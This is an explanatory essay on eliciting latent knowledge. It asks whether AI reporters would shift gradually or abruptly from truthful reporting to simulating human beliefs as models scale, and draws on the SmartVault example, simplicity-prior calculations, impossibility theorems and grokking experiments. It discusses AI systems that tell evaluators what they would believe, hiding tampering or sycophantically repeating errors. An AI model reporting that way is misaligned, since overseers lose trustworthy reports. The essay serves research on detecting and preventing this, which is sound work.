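# Whether AI systems would shift gradually or abruptly from truthful reporting to simulating human beliefs as they grow

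## Truthful reporters, human simulators and the hope of early warning

Latent knowledge is the information that a model uses to make predictions but does not necessarily state when asked. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting the model to report this information, including facts that the people asking cannot check. The difficulty starts with the training data, which consists of questions with answers supplied by people. A model can fit this data by reporting its latent knowledge or by working out what a person would believe and reporting that. Both methods score equally well where people's answers are right, but they give different answers to questions that people would get wrong.

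A model might report truthfully when it is small and simulate human beliefs when it is large. If this change happened gradually over many model sizes, developers who tested each new model could see it coming. If it happened between one model and the next, they would get no warning from the tests.

### The SmartVault

The standard illustration comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on keeping powerful AI systems in line with human intentions. An AI runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. The AI uses a predictor, a model that has learned how the world behaves. The predictor takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would show afterwards. People judge whether such videos look good, a second model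 learns to predict their judgments, and the AI searches for actions that lead to good-looking videos. People don't have to understand the actions, and many are too complicated to follow.

The camera is the weak point, because some sequence of actions might swap the diamond for a fake, or cover the lens with a picture of the diamond, and the video would still look perfect. Yet the predictor must have represented the tampering somehow, or it could not have forecast what the camera would show afterward. Extra cameras would help, but ARC did not want to rely on them, because sophisticated plans might fool them all. ARC also thought it a bad sign if owners had to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

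Their alternative is for developers to add a reporter, a part of the model (or a separate model) trained to answer questions about what the predictor knows, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers train it on cases that people can judge with confidence, such as ones where a weak AI operates the vault and tampers with the camera only in obvious ways. The hope is that a reporter that answers these easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones honestly. Paul Christiano wrote in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021) that many machine-learning researchers who were optimistic about AI safety expected some strategy to produce this kind of generalisation in smart enough models.

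To show how it could fail, ARC imagined that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a web of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. The person's has a variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". A direct translator finds the diamond among the predictor's points and converts its position into the person's terms. A human simulator ignores most of what the predictor has worked out and computes what a person would conclude from seeing only the footage, the actions and the predicted video.

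| Case | What the camera shows | Where the diamond is | A person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, no tampering | Diamond on pedestal | On pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training, clumsy tampering | A screen sliding into view | Stolen | No | No | No |
| Later, undetectable tampering | Diamond on pedestal | Stolen | Yes | No | Yes |

Training only covers cases like those in the top two rows. Both reporters match every label there, so they have the same loss (the penalty for wrong answers that training reduces), and Christiano and colleagues could find no obvious reason why training would settle on one over the other. If the people labelling make a mistake, a human simulator scores better than a truthful reporter because it copies the mistake.

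Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into theorems. If the evaluator, whether a person or a program, makes mistakes in a pattern that a model can learn, every model that performs optimally simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that has no preference among optimal models may still produce the simulator. In their example, a model learns to judge computer code from an engineer's correct labels and is then given code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. Both "predict correctness" and "predict the engineer" were optimal policies in training.

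This second theorem rules out only a guarantee of honesty. It doesn't establish how likely an honest reporter is, or how that likelihood changes with the size of the model. Real training methods tend to produce some solutions rather than others, for instance those that are easier to learn. Which reporter is easier to learn may depend on the size of the predictor, which is why a shift with scale is worth worrying about.

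### The dispute over warning

ARC's researchers work on the worst case, so they drop a training strategy as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, even if that situation requires an AI far more capable than any that exists. One reason they gave is that a strategy might work up to about human level and fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to invent another. Christiano and colleagues thought it might be hard to "get clear warnings that our approaches may break down" until the danger was very close, and harder still if AI progress was fast. They also feared there would be little time between models becoming strong enough for straightforward experiments and people urgently needing the answers.

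None of this is a forecast of failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for solutions, says the bad cases "may or may not come up in practice". The 2021 report says that knowing where a strategy could fail shows people what to measure.

Christiano had sounded more hopeful about measurement earlier the same year. *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021) proposed testing whether models that learn to answer honestly in some categories stay honest in another. If they did, Christiano expected the results to suggest "quantities to measure continuously" for the first signs of trouble. The concern was a broad relative of the human simulator, a model that tells people what they want to hear because this earns a good score. Christiano did not expect this failure in systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, but thought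 simple forms of it should arise much earlier than deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training as part of a longer plan. Telling people what they want to hear requires no long-term planning or understanding of the training process.

The two positions share an author and are easier to reconcile than they look, because a behavior can appear early without spreading gradually. A crude habit of pleasing people could appear years before strategic deception and still go from rare to dominant between one model and the next. The habit would then give developers early warning of deception, but nothing would have warned them of the habit itself. *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* also concedes that nobody can tell whether answers are honest in the cases that matter most, so developers can only track honesty on substitute questions whose answers they already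 know.

### What would count as gradual

A direct translator and a human simulator would give different answers to some questions. The transition width is the range of scale over which the share of these questions that a model answers like a simulator rises from 10% to 90%. Scale can mean the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the amount of training data or the amount of computation, as long as the measure stays the same. A shift is gradual if its transition width is large compared with the gap in scale between successive models, and abrupt if the width is small compared with that gap.

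If each model in a series has ten times the parameters of the one before, and the transition spans a factor of 100 in parameters, about two models will land inside it and developers will see intermediate results. If the transition spans a factor of two, the chance that any model lands inside it is only about 30%, assuming the shift is equally likely to fall anywhere between the sizes. Whether the shift appears gradual or abrupt therefore depends partly on the developer, who can make an abrupt shift appear gradual by training more sizes in between.

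Leaving out the questions on which the reporters agree avoids a false alarm. A reporter could be a human simulator from the start and look truthful for as long as the vault's AI tries nothing that people would miss. Once the AI's plans exceed human understanding, false answers appear, although the reporter has not changed. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* contains an example. A robber raises a screen in front of the camera, with a film of the diamond playing on it. The first attempt takes one second, the next half a second, and so on, until the tenth, at about two thousandths of a second, fits between two frames. The human simulator reports the diamond missing nine times and then present, because a person could no longer see the screen go up, even though the model is the same throughout. The direct translator answers almost identically on the ninth and tenth attempts.

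Even a real shift from truthful reporting to simulating human beliefs can look sudden or smooth, depending on whether one looks at a single question, a single trained model, or an average over many questions and models.

Performance on a single question often jumps sharply as models grow. Michaud and colleagues argued in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that models acquire skills in discrete units. If so, performance should change sharply at some scale on an example that needs one unit, and improve smoothly on an example that needs many. They found both patterns when language models predicted individual words or word fragments, but warned that some of the sharp changes could be noise because they lacked repeated runs at each model size.

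*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included such repeats, with ten runs at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On one test item, which asks a model to continue a repeated string of numbers, the probability of the right answer stayed very small and then jumped between two saved copies of the same model. The timing of the jump varied with the random seed, the number that sets a model's starting weights. Larger models made this jump earlier on average, and some small ones never made it. The theory behind this is not settled. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a model of learning in which networks pick up such units gradually and in parallel, rather than one by one.

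Whether a single trained model shifts gradually or abruptly depends on whether its answers to different questions flip from truthful to simulator-like at about the same size. If each question has its own flipping point, the share of simulator-like answers at a given size is the share of flipping points below that size. That share rises smoothly if the flipping points are spread out, however sharp each flip is. But a reporter that adopts one general method for every question, as in ARC's story, would flip on most of them at once.

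Otherwise identical models can also diverge by chance. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for agreeing with users' sums, even wrong ones. The size of the reward depended on how suggestible the evaluator was supposed to be, which a label in each prompt described. They then tested the model with a label for a strict evaluator. Across nine runs that differed only in seed, the model agreed with wrong sums 21.6% of the time on average, against 47.9% for runs without labels. Six of the nine runs had learned to follow the label and three had stayed sycophantic, so the average was not typical of either group. Although model size never varied, training only one of the nine would have given a misleading picture of the others.

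An average over many models can hide the same kind of split as size changes. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks on addition from hundreds of random seeds and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. At many sizes, the runs fell into a successful cluster and a failing one. Larger networks were more likely to succeed, so the mean score rose more evenly with size, while the most common score jumped at a certain size. The clusters remained when a continuous measure of error replaced all-or-nothing marking. The smoother mean offers limited reassurance, because the successful cluster itself appeared abruptly once networks reached a minimum capacity, and developers of large models cannot afford hundreds of seeds, so they see only one run per size. These networks were also gaining a skill, and a shift from truthful reporting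 to simulating human beliefs need not follow the same pattern.

### Why the evidence is indirect

No published study measures the transition width of the shift itself. To do so, researchers would need questions on which a model knows the truth and people would be wrong, and they would have to know both answers. Such questions are scarce, and establishing what a model knows without relying on what it says is an unsolved problem. Researchers would also have to train reporters on easier questions at many model sizes, with several seeds at each size. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues were still calling for studies of how honest behaviour generalises from easy questions to hard ones.

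Existing studies instead provide indirect evidence, each on one part of the question. Tests of how well models predict people's answers, and how often they repeat people's errors, are a proxy for the ability to simulate a human, but they cannot show that a reporter would use that ability. Studies of sycophancy, the habit of fitting answers to a user's stated view at the expense of accuracy, come closer to showing this. But in these studies the user has already stated the belief, so the model does not have to infer what someone would conclude from a video.

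Some tests compare what a model says at different times. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) counts a statement as honest if, under pressure, the model repeats a belief it stated earlier. Among openly available models, larger ones tended to be more accurate but not consistently more honest. This test is an imperfect proxy for the gap between what a model knows and what it reports, because a consistent human simulator would give the human answer both times and pass.

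Probes are small classifiers that read a property such as truth from a model's internal activations, so they don't rely on what the model reports. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeats an experiment in which researchers trained models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained only on prompts without "Bob" could recover the right answer in prompts with it. This resembles finding latent knowledge beneath a false report, except that the researchers had trained the models to give the false answers. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) is the closest laboratory analogue of the vault camera, since the task is to detect when measurements look good because something has tampered with them. It tests detection methods, and their success or failure need not reveal when a reporter would shift from truthful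 reporting to simulating human beliefs.

Experiments with weak supervisors come closest to the training set-up. A less capable model stands in for the fallible human and supplies the labels, and researchers check whether a stronger model copies its mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the best-known result, in which a GPT-4-level model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model still recovered a substantial part of the gap between them. More labels may undo some of this gain. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), which trained language models on a teacher model's outputs, larger students beat their smaller teacher only while those outputs were limited. With enough of them, the student's error rose again until it matched the teacher's. The student drifted towards the labeller as data grew, but the experiment does not establish whether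 the same drift would occur as models grow.

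## Theory: when simulating a human becomes the cheaper solution

The main theoretical reason to expect a shift with scale is that the easier reporter to learn may change as the predictor grows. A direct translator has to connect the predictor's knowledge to human concepts, and that connection may get longer and more complicated in a bigger predictor. A human simulator only needs a model of how people reason, which stays about the same size for any predictor. If so, the simulator eventually becomes simpler than the translator, at a scale called the crossover.

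### Why translation may get harder

Christiano and colleagues reached this argument while considering a possible remedy, which is to penalize complexity in the training loss so that training picks the simplest of the reporters that answer equally well. This should help when the predictor is small. A human simulator has to contain the whole human model, including the concepts, the relations between them and a procedure for drawing conclusions from a video, whereas a direct translator needs only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms. Developers could widen the gap by training a reporter for one narrow kind of question, such as where the diamond is. The translator would then need only a few definitions, while the simulator would still need the entire human model.

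The remedy stops working if the predictor gets large enough. To report how many people are in a room, the translator needs a definition of a person in the predictor's terms. That definition might be fairly short if the predictor models the world as rigid bodies, but it grows with each extra layer if the predictor uses molecules, atoms or fields. Christiano and colleagues saw no obvious upper bound on the translator's complexity. The simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, because it takes the predicted video and works out what a person would conclude from it.

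They admitted that the physics example was not very realistic and could not go on forever, since the physical world has finite complexity. They worried more about mismatches where the predictor's concepts are neither more detailed nor more abstract than ours, and people might not recognise them as concepts. They already found it plausible that translation was quite complex for the neural networks of 2021.

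The argument is about growth in the distance between the predictor's concepts and people's, which the number of parameters measures only roughly. As a caricature, Christiano and colleagues imagined a method that works for tidy predictors of up to a billion parameters. It might keep working for a realistic, messy predictor of up to a trillion, because most of the messy model's parameters would not belong to a single model of the world. So even someone who fully accepted the argument could be wrong by a factor of a thousand about the number of parameters at which the crossover happens.

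### The Game of Life case

Christiano and colleagues also used John Conway's Game of Life to build a version of the argument precise enough to check. The world is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are, and all other cells die or stay dead. The predictor has these rules and keeps a probability distribution over possible histories of the grid. It discards the histories that contradict its observations and predicts from the rest.

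The people in this world see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, not individual cells, and they have learned to think in terms of objects. One type of object has five cells and moves diagonally. Another has thirteen and moves in a straight line at twice the speed. When two objects collide, they turn into something people call "Active", which grows and shrinks at random and sometimes decays into an object of another type.

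Now someone asks how likely a certain object is to be at a certain place and time. The direct translator looks up the exact pattern of cells that makes up the object, checks each of the predictor's possible histories for that pattern, and adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain it. For each history, the human simulator works out the block counts people would have seen and what they would have concluded from them.

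Most of these steps are simple to specify. The translator's complexity comes from its dictionary, which pairs each object with a pattern of cells, and the simulator's comes from the rules for how objects move, collide and decay. As the objects get bigger, the dictionary grows in proportion to the number of cells, because it has to record every one. The rules grow more slowly, since a huge spaceship (a pattern that travels across the grid) still moves in some direction at some speed. Once the objects are big enough, the dictionary is longer than the rules. The translator's running time also grows faster than the simulator's, because finding an object means checking all its cells, whereas people's observations are assumed to get coarser as the objects grow.

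This shows that a crossover is possible in a fully specified world, but not that one is likely in ours. Christiano and colleagues assume, rather than derive, that the rules grow more slowly. The dictionary also may not grow linearly, because a short program can generate a pattern of a million cells if the pattern consists of repeated parts.

They suggest something similar themselves. A reporter could store a few facts about diamonds (they are rare, hard and sparkly, and come from the earth's mantle) and search the predictor for whatever fits them. These facts might take far less space than a full definition, but the search might find "whatever people would take for a diamond" instead. If the reporter could avoid that, the translator's complexity would grow much more slowly, and the crossover would come later or never.

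### A worked example

An example can show how sharp the switch would be, though its numbers are only illustrative because nobody has measured these description lengths in a real model. Let n be the number of cells in the patterns that the translator has to describe, and suppose the translator takes n bits to specify. Suppose the simulator takes 200 + 10√n bits, with 200 for a fixed model of human reasoning and 10√n for object dynamics, which grow slowly with n. The two lengths are equal when n = 200 + 10√n, which gives √n = 20 and n = 400.

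Suppose also that training picks a solution with probability proportional to 2^(−cost), so each extra bit of cost halves the solution's probability. This is a simplicity prior, a standard way to formalize a preference for simple solutions. The odds between the two reporters then depend only on the difference between their costs.

| n | Translator (bits) | Simulator (bits) | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
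| 100 | 100 | 300 | 2^200 to 1 for the translator |
| 380 | 380 | 394.9 | About 31,000 to 1 for the translator |
| 400 | 400 | 400 | Even |
| 420 | 420 | 404.9 | About 34,000 to 1 for the simulator |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 516.2 | About 2^484 to 1 for the simulator |

Between n = 380 and n = 420, the translator grows by only 40 bits and the simulator by 10. But the odds depend exponentially on the difference in bits, so they go from overwhelmingly favouring the translator to overwhelmingly favouring the simulator. The chance of getting a simulator rises from 10% to 90% between about n = 396 and n = 404, a transition width of only 2% of n. These odds apply to a single training run, so close to the crossover, two runs that differ only in their random seed could produce a translator in one case and a simulator in the other.

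Moving from a 10% chance to a 90% chance takes a change of about 6.3 bits in relative cost, whatever costs are assumed in the example. The odds go from 9 to 1 against to 9 to 1 in favour, and each of these corresponds to a difference of log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Under this prior, a shift is gradual only if the difference between the two costs changes by less than 6.3 bits from one model to the next, which would be very slow if the descriptions run to thousands of bits. Multiplying both costs in the example by 100 leaves the crossover at n = 400 but narrows the transition from 2% of n to 0.02%.

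### What wrong labels do

Suppose that ten of 128 training examples have wrong labels, all in cases where a person would predictably get the answer wrong. The simulator reproduces these mistakes with no extra bits. The translator needs a list of exceptions, which adds 70 bits because it takes 7 bits to pick out one example from 128. This lowers the crossover from n = 400, its value with perfect labels, to about n = 305.

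This only works if the mistakes are predictable. If the labeller sometimes presses the wrong key by accident, the simulator can't predict that either, so both reporters need the list and the crossover stays where it was. Friedl and colleagues likewise distinguish systematic mistakes, which a model can learn, from noise, which may leave the incentive for honesty intact.

The number of predictable mistakes needed to make the simulator the favoured solution falls from about 20 at n = 200 to about 10 at n = 300 and only two at n = 380. With clean labels, the reporter would almost certainly be truthful at all three sizes, so tests of its answers would not reveal that its tolerance for mistakes was steadily shrinking. In principle, developers could measure this tolerance at each size by planting human-like mistakes in copies of the training set, which would let them track the gradual approach to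 an abrupt switch.

In this example, the translator's advantage peaks at 225 bits, at n = 25. If the labels contain 33 predictable mistakes at 7 bits each, or 231 bits, the simulator needs fewer bits in total at every size. The reporter would then be a simulator from the start, and there would be no shift to detect. More training data can also favour the simulator, even if the predictor stays the same size. At a fixed error rate, ten times as many labels bring ten times as many mistakes, while the translator itself takes no more bits to describe.

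Christiano and colleagues regarded wrong labels as the more manageable problem. If training favours the translator when the labels are perfect, it should still do so when few enough of them are wrong. They estimated that if a translator needs only 10,000 examples, it can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. Developers could penalise only those answers that a person is confident are worse than some alternative. They could also train an AI critic to point out how the labeller might be wrong, or recheck the few labels that influence the reporter unusually strongly. None of this helps if the labels are perfect and the simulator is still simpler than the translator, so Christiano and colleagues concentrated on that case.

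### Many crossovers instead of one

The worked example treats all questions alike, so it has a single crossover. Suppose instead that each type of question has its own crossover, and that the crossovers are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from n = 100 to n = 10,000. The share of question types that get simulator-like answers then passes 10% at about n = 158, reaches 50% at n = 1,000 and passes 90% at about n = 6,310. The transition width is a factor of 40, so a developer who made n ten times larger with each model would have one or two models within the transition.

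This is the best theoretical case for early warning, but it relies on question types switching from truthful reporting to simulation independently. They may switch together, because the part of a simulator that requires the most resources is its model of human reasoning, and Christiano and colleagues expect a simulator to need all of that model to answer even one type of question well. Using the model for a second type would then require few additional resources.

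Suppose there are ten types of question, and each needs its own translator of n bits. If each type had a separate reporter, which could be either a translator or a simulator of 200 + 10√n bits, all ten reporters would switch to simulation at n = 400. A single reporter for all ten types would need either ten translators, totaling 10n bits, or one human model of 200 + 10√n bits that works for every type. These are the same size at n = 25, so all ten types would switch together at a sixteenth of the previous value of n.

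That is an extreme case. Translators can also share parts, since a definition of "inside" is useful for many questions, and this would raise the crossover point again. But sharing the human model still tends to make the shift earlier and more abrupt, so a developer who wanted gradual warning might do better with several narrow reporters than with a single general one.

A smooth average would also not show which types of question had switched from truthful reporting to simulating human beliefs. At n = 158, only a tenth of them have switched, but that tenth could include the question of whether someone has tampered with the camera.

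### Where the argument could fail

Gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to lower the loss, does not pick solutions at random with weights of 2^(−cost). Techniques such as weight decay, which keeps parameters small, favor simplicity only roughly. A weaker preference for simplicity would widen the transition, though perhaps not by much. With weights of 2^(−cost/10), the switch in the worked example runs from about n = 357 to n = 442, a factor of only 1.24. A bigger problem is that gradient descent improves step by step from its starting point, so it may settle on the first reporter it reaches even when a simpler one exists. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks switch between solutions this sharply.

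Dependence on the starting point could help keep reporters truthful, but only if developers adapt each reporter from the last instead of training it from scratch. Several entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed doing this for a sequence of gradually larger predictors. In the worked example, going from n = 400 to n = 440 adds 40 bits to an existing translator, whereas replacing it with a simulator takes about 410. If n grows by 10% at a time, updating the translator takes fewer bits than replacing it until n is almost 15,000. If n doubles each time, starting from 100, this holds up to n = 800 but not at the next step. If n grows tenfold from 100, replacing the translator takes fewer bits at the first step.

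The Alignment Research Center's objection was that a predictor may acquire a new way of predicting. In the Game of Life, it might start to track whole moving objects as well as individual cells. Even if the new method contributes very little to the predictions at first, a full translator immediately needs a complete second dictionary for it. This makes the translator abruptly more complex, and it may be simpler to add a human simulator for the new part. The likely result is a reporter that translates some of the predictor's knowledge and simulates a person for the rest. Such mixtures are useful for early warning because they produce intermediate results. But if the reporter chooses between translating and simulating according to how the predictor stores a fact, test questions will reveal the simulator only if they happen to involve facts that the reporter handles by simulation.

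**Reusing a model of people.** The worked example assumes the simulator needs 200 bits for its human model, but a predictor that has learned to forecast what people do may already contain one. Christiano and colleagues thought a reporter trained jointly with the predictor would almost inevitably reuse this model. They set the possibility aside because the reporter could still model people by itself if developers blocked the reuse. If reuse cuts the 200 bits to 20, the crossover falls from n = 400 to about n = 137. A small predictor might not have a good enough model of people to reuse. In that case, as the predictor grew, the simulator would need fewer bits while the translator needed more. The two bit counts would then cross at a steeper angle, making the transition even narrower.

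Developers could penalise the time a reporter takes to answer, and this might reverse the direction of the shift. A translator can look up the results of the difficult reasoning the predictor has already done to make its forecast, whereas a simulator has to reason from the video again. The translator might still be slow, because in a predictor with ten trillion variables even a simple question might mean looking at a great many of them. Penalising complexity has a similar weakness. But if the time saved by looking up results grows with the predictor, larger predictors would favour the translator, and a reporter that simulated people at small scale could become truthful at large scale.

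This works only if the training questions take the simulator longer to answer than they take the translator. If a person's conclusions are easy to compute in every training example, the simulator's running time is fixed, and a big enough predictor makes the translator slower than the simulator. Very hard questions don't necessarily help, since neither reporter could decode an encrypted message, for example. Christiano and colleagues still found this approach much more hopeful than penalising complexity, and could not rule out that a clever enough dataset would make it work.

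They also considered penalising a reporter according to how much of the predictor's computation must finish before it can answer. A translator can report a theft as soon as the predictor has computed that it happens, but a simulator has to wait for the finished video, in case it contains a clue that a person would notice. The counterexample is a robber who hacks the camera first and goes through with the theft only if nobody will be able to tell. After the hack, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it is. A reporter under pressure to answer quickly could say "safe" at that point.

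Another option is to check whether a reporter's answers are consistent across many situations, which would make simulation more demanding. Christiano and colleagues suspected that a bad reporter could still pass by using a model of the world somewhat better than a person's but far smaller than the predictor. In their illustration, this intermediate model is twice the size of the human one, while the predictor is a trillion times the size. Such checks would delay the crossover without removing it. In the worked example, raising the fixed number of bits the simulator needs from 200 to 1,000 moves the crossover from n = 400 to about n = 1,370. The transition then takes up only about 0.5% of n, which makes it more abrupt relative to n.

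**Shared concepts.** The argument depends on translation continuing to get harder. It might not, because human concepts are useful for predicting the world people live in, and the human language that models are trained on is full of them. Christiano and colleagues accepted that language models might think mostly in human concepts. They found it just as possible that some of this thinking was quite alien, and that models would become harder to understand as they overtook people. If the number of bits needed for the translator in the worked example levelled off at 300, the simulator would never need fewer. Evidence that today's models share human concepts is reassuring about those models, but the concepts of larger models could still diverge from human ones.

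**Other bad reporters.** The human simulator is one example of a broader problem, which *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* describes as a reporter that reasons for itself instead of reading the predictor's knowledge. Such a reporter could reason somewhat differently from a person and still fail on questions well beyond human ability. If a thousand of these fitted the data with the same penalty as the human simulator, their combined weight would be equivalent to lowering that penalty by about ten bits, which moves the crossover only from n = 400 to n = 387. They could affect the measurements more seriously, because a reporter that avoids some common human errors would look truthful on test questions based on those errors but might still miss tampering that no person could detect.

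### What the impossibility theorems add

In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues published two theorems showing that training can produce a simulator, but the theorems are not enough to calculate how quickly this happens or at what size.

The theorems use causal influence diagrams, networks of variables linked by cause and effect, with nodes for an agent's decisions and its score. An agent is robustly capable if it chooses the best available policy under every change in conditions it might face. Its answer is honest if it gives the value to which the agent assigns the highest probability. The evaluator awards one point for an answer that matches its own best guess, and nothing otherwise.

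The theorem for clean labels has a short proof. If the evaluator is always right in training, an agent that pursues the evaluator's approval everywhere counts as robustly capable in training, just as an honest agent does. A training strategy that does not distinguish between robustly capable agents may therefore produce the approval-seeking one.

Here "indifferent" means that, for all the developers know, training may output either agent. The definition does not involve probabilities. In the worked example, both reporters are possible at n = 380 and at n = 420, so the theorem gives the same result at both sizes, although the odds differ between them by a factor of about a billion.

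Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, which they list as a limitation. The agent therefore has nothing to translate, so the paper leaves out the growing difficulty of translation that drives the crossover. It also doesn't include model size. The paper does include a different threshold, a level of capability beyond which an agent with enough information always guesses correctly, so its honest answers are also true.

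The theorem for learnable mistakes is stronger because it implies that every robustly capable agent is a simulator. It holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the state of the world and the model's answer affects only its score. It also requires the agent to be exactly optimal, which real training on limited data may not achieve. In the worked example with ten wrong labels, the translator is the simpler reporter below n = 305 because memorising ten exceptions takes fewer bits than modelling human reasoning. That translator would score slightly below the optimum on new examples where the labeller makes the same kinds of mistake, so the theorem does not apply to it.

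## Controlled experiments on abrupt and gradual switches in trained networks

Real networks might not switch between solutions as sharply as the crossover calculation implies. Researchers have studied such switches in small networks that can fit their training data in two known ways. None of these networks reports what a predictor knows, but the logic is similar because both solutions do well in training, and special test questions show which one the network is using. Most of the experiments vary the amount of data or the length of training, and only some vary network size. Successive AI models usually grow in all three at once.

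### When memorising stops being the cheaper solution

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, starts getting new examples right. Varma, Shah and colleagues studied this with modular addition in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs. A one-layer transformer (a small version of the network behind most language models) can memorise the pairs in its training set, or it can learn a trigonometric method that works for all of them.

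Because of weight decay, training favours whichever solution gives confident answers with smaller parameters. Each extra training pair gives a memorising network more to store, while the general method stays the same. Memorising should therefore need smaller parameters than the general method only below some critical dataset size. The argument about reporters has the same form, with the direct translator corresponding to memorising because it is the solution that needs more resources as scale increases.

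Varma and colleagues measured how large a network's parameters must be to memorise and to use the general method. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, needed larger parameters to reach the same confidence. Networks that relied almost entirely on the general method needed parameters of the same size at every dataset size. Developers might be able to do something similar with reporters by training one on answers that contain human mistakes and another on correct answers to the same hard questions, then comparing how large their parameters must be at several predictor sizes. They could only do this for questions whose correct answers they know.

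The theory also predicted that a network that had learned the general method from all the pairs would go back to memorising if it was then trained further on a subset below the critical size. This would happen even though the network already got every pair in the subset right. Varma and colleagues called this "ungrokking" and observed it in their experiments. Accuracy on the other pairs dropped from high to near zero over a narrow range of subset sizes, and the strength of weight decay did not affect where the drop occurred. The theory had predicted that the drop would be sharp and that its location would not depend on weight decay, but it gave no value for the critical size.

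The drop in accuracy looks less abrupt when the subset sizes are closely spaced. One set of runs used seven sizes from 390 to 1,494 pairs, each about 25% larger than the one before. Some networks trained on around 800 to 1,000 pairs settled at roughly 70% accuracy, and final accuracy rose smoothly with dataset size. With bigger steps between sizes, Varma and colleagues might have missed the intermediate results.

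Where the switch happened also depended on a network's history. One network that started from scratch took around 2,000 pairs to reach about 70% accuracy, more than twice as many as networks that already knew the general method. Varma and colleagues concluded that a single critical size was an oversimplification, because the starting point affects which solutions training finds. This gives some support to adapting each reporter from the previous one instead of training it from scratch, since a network that starts with the good solution may keep it where a new network would not find it.

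Chance also affected the outcome. In one experiment, 200 networks were trained from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, slightly above the estimated critical size, with ten random seeds at each of 20 sizes. At least six ended up partway between memorising and generalising. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully.

Varma and colleagues made measurements inside the network that may be the most useful result for early warning. They separated the part of the network's output that came from the trigonometric method from the rest, which they attributed to memorising. The ratio between the two changed steadily with dataset size, over six orders of magnitude. Accuracy changes sharply with this ratio, because the stronger solution determines the answer. Someone tracking the ratio could therefore have seen it moving while almost all the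 answers were still right. But Varma and colleagues warned that their calculation tended to overstate the trigonometric method's share. They could calculate the ratio only because earlier researchers had worked out that method in detail, and nobody has a comparable description of a direct translator.

Varma and colleagues also explained that the switch was sharp in this task because its solutions either memorise or generalise, with nothing in between. A reporter that mixed translation and simulation would be an intermediate solution, so the switch from one to the other might be less sharp.

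### Networks that blend two solutions

In the simplicity-prior calculation, each training run ends with either a translator or a simulator, and only the odds change. A single network can also use two solutions at once. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports this in three kinds of task. In the simplest, a transformer sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the colour of the next one. It can memorise the urns from training and work out which one the balls came from, or it can estimate the mix of colours from the balls alone, which also works for new urns.

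The experiments varied the number of urns and the length of training. Networks memorised when there were few urns and generalised when there were many. With an intermediate number, they generalised first and switched to memorising as training went on. Near the switch, their predictions were a weighted average of the memorising and generalising solutions.

Wurgaft and colleagues could predict the weights from a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In their theory, the log odds in favour of memorising are

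γN^(1−α)ΔL − P

where N is the length of training, ΔL is how much better memorising fits the training data, and P is the extra penalty for its complexity. The penalty for each solution grows with K^β, where K is its complexity, estimated by compressing the code and data it needs. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to some of the trained networks. The predicted weights had correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 with the networks' actual positions between the two solutions. The formula also predicted when networks would switch from generalising to memorising, although the last two switches it was tested on were off the predicted curve.

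Under the formula, the weight on memorising rises from 10% to 90% as the log odds go from −2.2 to 2.2. If α is 0.5 and P is 10, this transition requires training to become about 2.4 times as long. If P is 100, training only has to become 9% longer. So the switch is gradual when the two solutions are similar in complexity and abrupt when one is far more complex, as a full model of human reasoning might be.

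This is the best evidence that a theory like the one behind the crossover can predict where a real network will switch. But developers could not yet use such a theory to forecast a switch. They would have to fit its constants using only networks from before the switch and know both solutions well enough to estimate their complexity.

Wurgaft and colleagues also varied the width of one part of the network, which is the closest they came to varying model size. Wider networks memorised more. The fitted value of β fell as width increased, which suggests that larger networks penalise complexity less. If that held for reporters, the switch could become more gradual in larger models. In the worked example of the crossover, where β was in effect 1, the chance of a simulator rose from 10% to 90% between n = 396 and n = 404. With β = 0.5, the same rise would occur between about n = 248 and n = 585.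 The crossover would stay at n = 400, because two solutions of equal complexity get equal penalties whatever β is.

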